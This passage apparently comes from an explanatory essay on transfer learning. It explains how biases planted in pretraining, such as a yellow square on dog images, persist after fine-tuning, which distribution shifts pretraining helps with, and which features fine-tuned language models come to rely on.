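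Suppose a model has two inputs, a cue for the right class and the presence of a small yellow square. Pretraining has given the square a weight of −3. If fine-tuning sets the cue's weight to 2, an image with the cue scores 2 and the model classifies it correctly. Adding a yellow square lowers the score to −1 and flips the answer. The fine-tuning data could not have revealed this problem because none of its images contain a square.

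Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted this bias in real networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and adapted the network to other image datasets without squares. They then pasted squares onto test images and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. Because a square also covers part of the picture, they compared each network with one pretrained on unaltered images.

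With frozen features, the square caused more errors in the biased network on every downstream dataset tested. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Other architectures seemed more robust than the ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, so the size of the inherited bias in that setting may not generalize. The original network was more sensitive to the square when it had appeared more often in pretraining, but the bias in the adapted network showed no clear relation to that frequency.

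The researchers also tried to remove the bias by placing squares at random across all the downstream classes. Full fine-tuning on these images eliminated the bias, as the linear theory suggests, because the square was now unrelated to the class. With frozen features, some of the bias remained. The square probably affects many of the same units as useful features, so a linear classifier can't ignore the square without losing some of those features.

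Ordinary features transfer in the same way. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which every dog appeared with a person and no cat did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs without any people. Even after full fine-tuning, a person in the photograph still pushed the network towards answering "dog". In another test, they pretrained on faces with 4,000 old men but only 1,000 old women, and with the proportions reversed for young faces. After fine-tuning on women only, with equal numbers of young and old, the network still tended to classify men as old.

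Standard ImageNet pretraining has similar effects even when nothing is planted. A yellow circle makes an ImageNet network more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a pattern of crossed wires makes it more likely to predict "chain-link fence". CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when Salman and colleagues overlaid these patterns on its test images, the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes, while networks trained from scratch were hardly affected.

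In these cases, the adapted network fails because it responds to a feature that training from scratch would have left out or ignored. If pretraining had suppressed that feature, it would not have caused the failure. Richer representations, such as those from joined networks, might therefore also contain more shortcuts, and whoever adapts them needs data that show which features to ignore.

### Which distribution shifts pretraining helps with

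The term P w₀ can also be useful. If the second input in the example were a reliable cue that appears only in night photographs, a network fine-tuned on daytime photographs would keep its pretrained weight on that cue and do better at night than one trained from scratch. Within the subspace W, however, the fine-tuning data alone determine the learned weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues infer, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

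They call a shift "in-support" if the new inputs could plausibly have appeared in the fine-tuning data. For example, cats might be mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors in the fine-tuning data, while the reverse is true in the new data. A shift from day to night is "out-of-support" because the fine-tuning data has no night photographs.

To test the rule, they measured effective robustness. For many shifts, the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on ordinary data closely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. If such networks with 80% accuracy on ordinary data usually score 60% on shifted data, a pretrained network that scores 80% and 65% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

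The researchers first made four artificial shifts of ImageNet and fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers in three ways. Two of the shifts introduced no new kinds of input. In one, a color tint that had matched the class stopped matching it, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness to either. It helped substantially with the other two shifts, which introduced random tints or upside-down images that had not occurred in fine-tuning.

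The researchers compared 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch on existing test sets. Some pretrained networks had high effective robustness on sketches of ImageNet objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, the best of the 55 gained only 1.80 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate sketches that could pass for ImageNet images from those that could not, and found that pretraining helped more with those that could not.

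Effective robustness excludes any gain that accompanies higher ordinary accuracy, and on small datasets that gain can be large. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, ImageNet pretraining raised worst-group accuracy under ordinary biased training from 6.9% to 74.9%, while average accuracy rose from 88.0% to 98.1%. The training data contained all the mismatched combinations, so by the rule of thumb pretraining should not have addressed the bias. On CelebA, where average accuracy barely changed, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy only from 39.8% to 46.9%.

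The likely explanation is that Waterbirds has very few mismatched images. A network trained from scratch can memorize them, whereas one that already has good bird features can generalize from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a similar argument about language models and regard it as a form of extrapolation. That reading keeps the rule consistent with the Waterbirds result but makes it harder to apply, because "in-support" then depends on how many examples of each combination the network has seen.

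The rule also implies that pretraining and last-layer retraining should fix different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on satellite images. The networks trained on images from 2002 to 2012, then had to classify images from 2016 and 2017 about equally well in every region of the world. Pretraining and last-layer retraining each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either method corrected alone.

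If a model learns to extrapolate during pretraining, its fine-tuning dataset can be small as long as it is unbiased. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The researchers edited photographs of women to give each woman the other hair color, and kept both versions. In the resulting dataset, gender, age and hairstyle don't predict hair color. A pretrained CLIP network fine-tuned on just 64 of these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness. The same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness.

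Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more images. The pretrained network also generalized better from women to men. For this task at least, CLIP had evidently kept the features needed to recognize hair color, and 64 examples were enough to select them. The third premise of the 2020 suggestion, that limited data cannot restore what the task needs, applies only when a feature has been lost.

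### Which features language models use

The same question arises for language models. Probes find rich linguistic features in pretrained models, but tests suggest that fine-tuned models often rely on simpler ones. Four studies from 2020 to 2023 examine what determines which features a fine-tuned model uses. Their models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the results show how pretraining can affect which features a model uses, but not which ones current models rely on.

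Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, related a feature's use after fine-tuning to how easily a probe could extract it beforehand. Ordinary probe accuracy is a poor measure of this, because it ignores how many examples the probe needed. *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes a measure that takes the number of examples into account, called minimum description length. It compares two ways of encoding n labels with k possible values:

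extractability = n log₂ k / L.

The numerator is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without using the representation. L is the number needed when a probe uses the representation to predict each new portion of the labels after training on the earlier portions. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the numerator is 1,000 bits. If the probe learns quickly and L is 200, extractability is 5. If it learns slowly and L is 800, extractability is 1.25, even if both probes end up equally accurate.

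Two things predicted whether a fine-tuned model would use a feature: how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contained for it. Suppose a model must judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and most contradictions contain a word such as "never". If the model can extract the meaning as easily as it can detect the word, it may rely on meaning after seeing only a few exceptions, or even none. If the meaning is hard to extract, it needs many more exceptions. Classifiers trained on representations with one strong and one weak feature similarly favored the strong one.

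Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes a model's choice of features. One test would be to train a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that makes a syntactic feature easier to extract, then see whether the fine-tuned model uses it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels.

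More pretraining can change which features a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT. The researchers first checked that a model represented both a linguistic feature and a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word. To see which feature it preferred, they then fine-tuned it on sentences whose labels fitted either one equally well. Models learned useful linguistic features early in pretraining, but they needed a lot of pretraining data before they preferred them to surface features.

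This is consistent with the rule that pretraining leaves biases in place. When two features always agree in the fine-tuning data, sentences on which they disagree are a new kind of input, and pretraining can affect how a model extrapolates to them. In the linear model, suppose the core feature and the shortcut are both +1 or both −1 in every example, and their pretrained weights are 3 and 1. Fine-tuning can only add the same amount to both weights, so the core feature's weight stays 2 larger. Once the features disagree in some examples, the data determine both weights, and in theory the difference left by pretraining disappears.

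Models can also show this kind of preference when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose examples fitted more than one rule. When judging movie reviews and similar texts, both versions generally followed sentiment over features such as length. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original version tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning. The researchers suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks, in which case later training taught the model which existing features to use.
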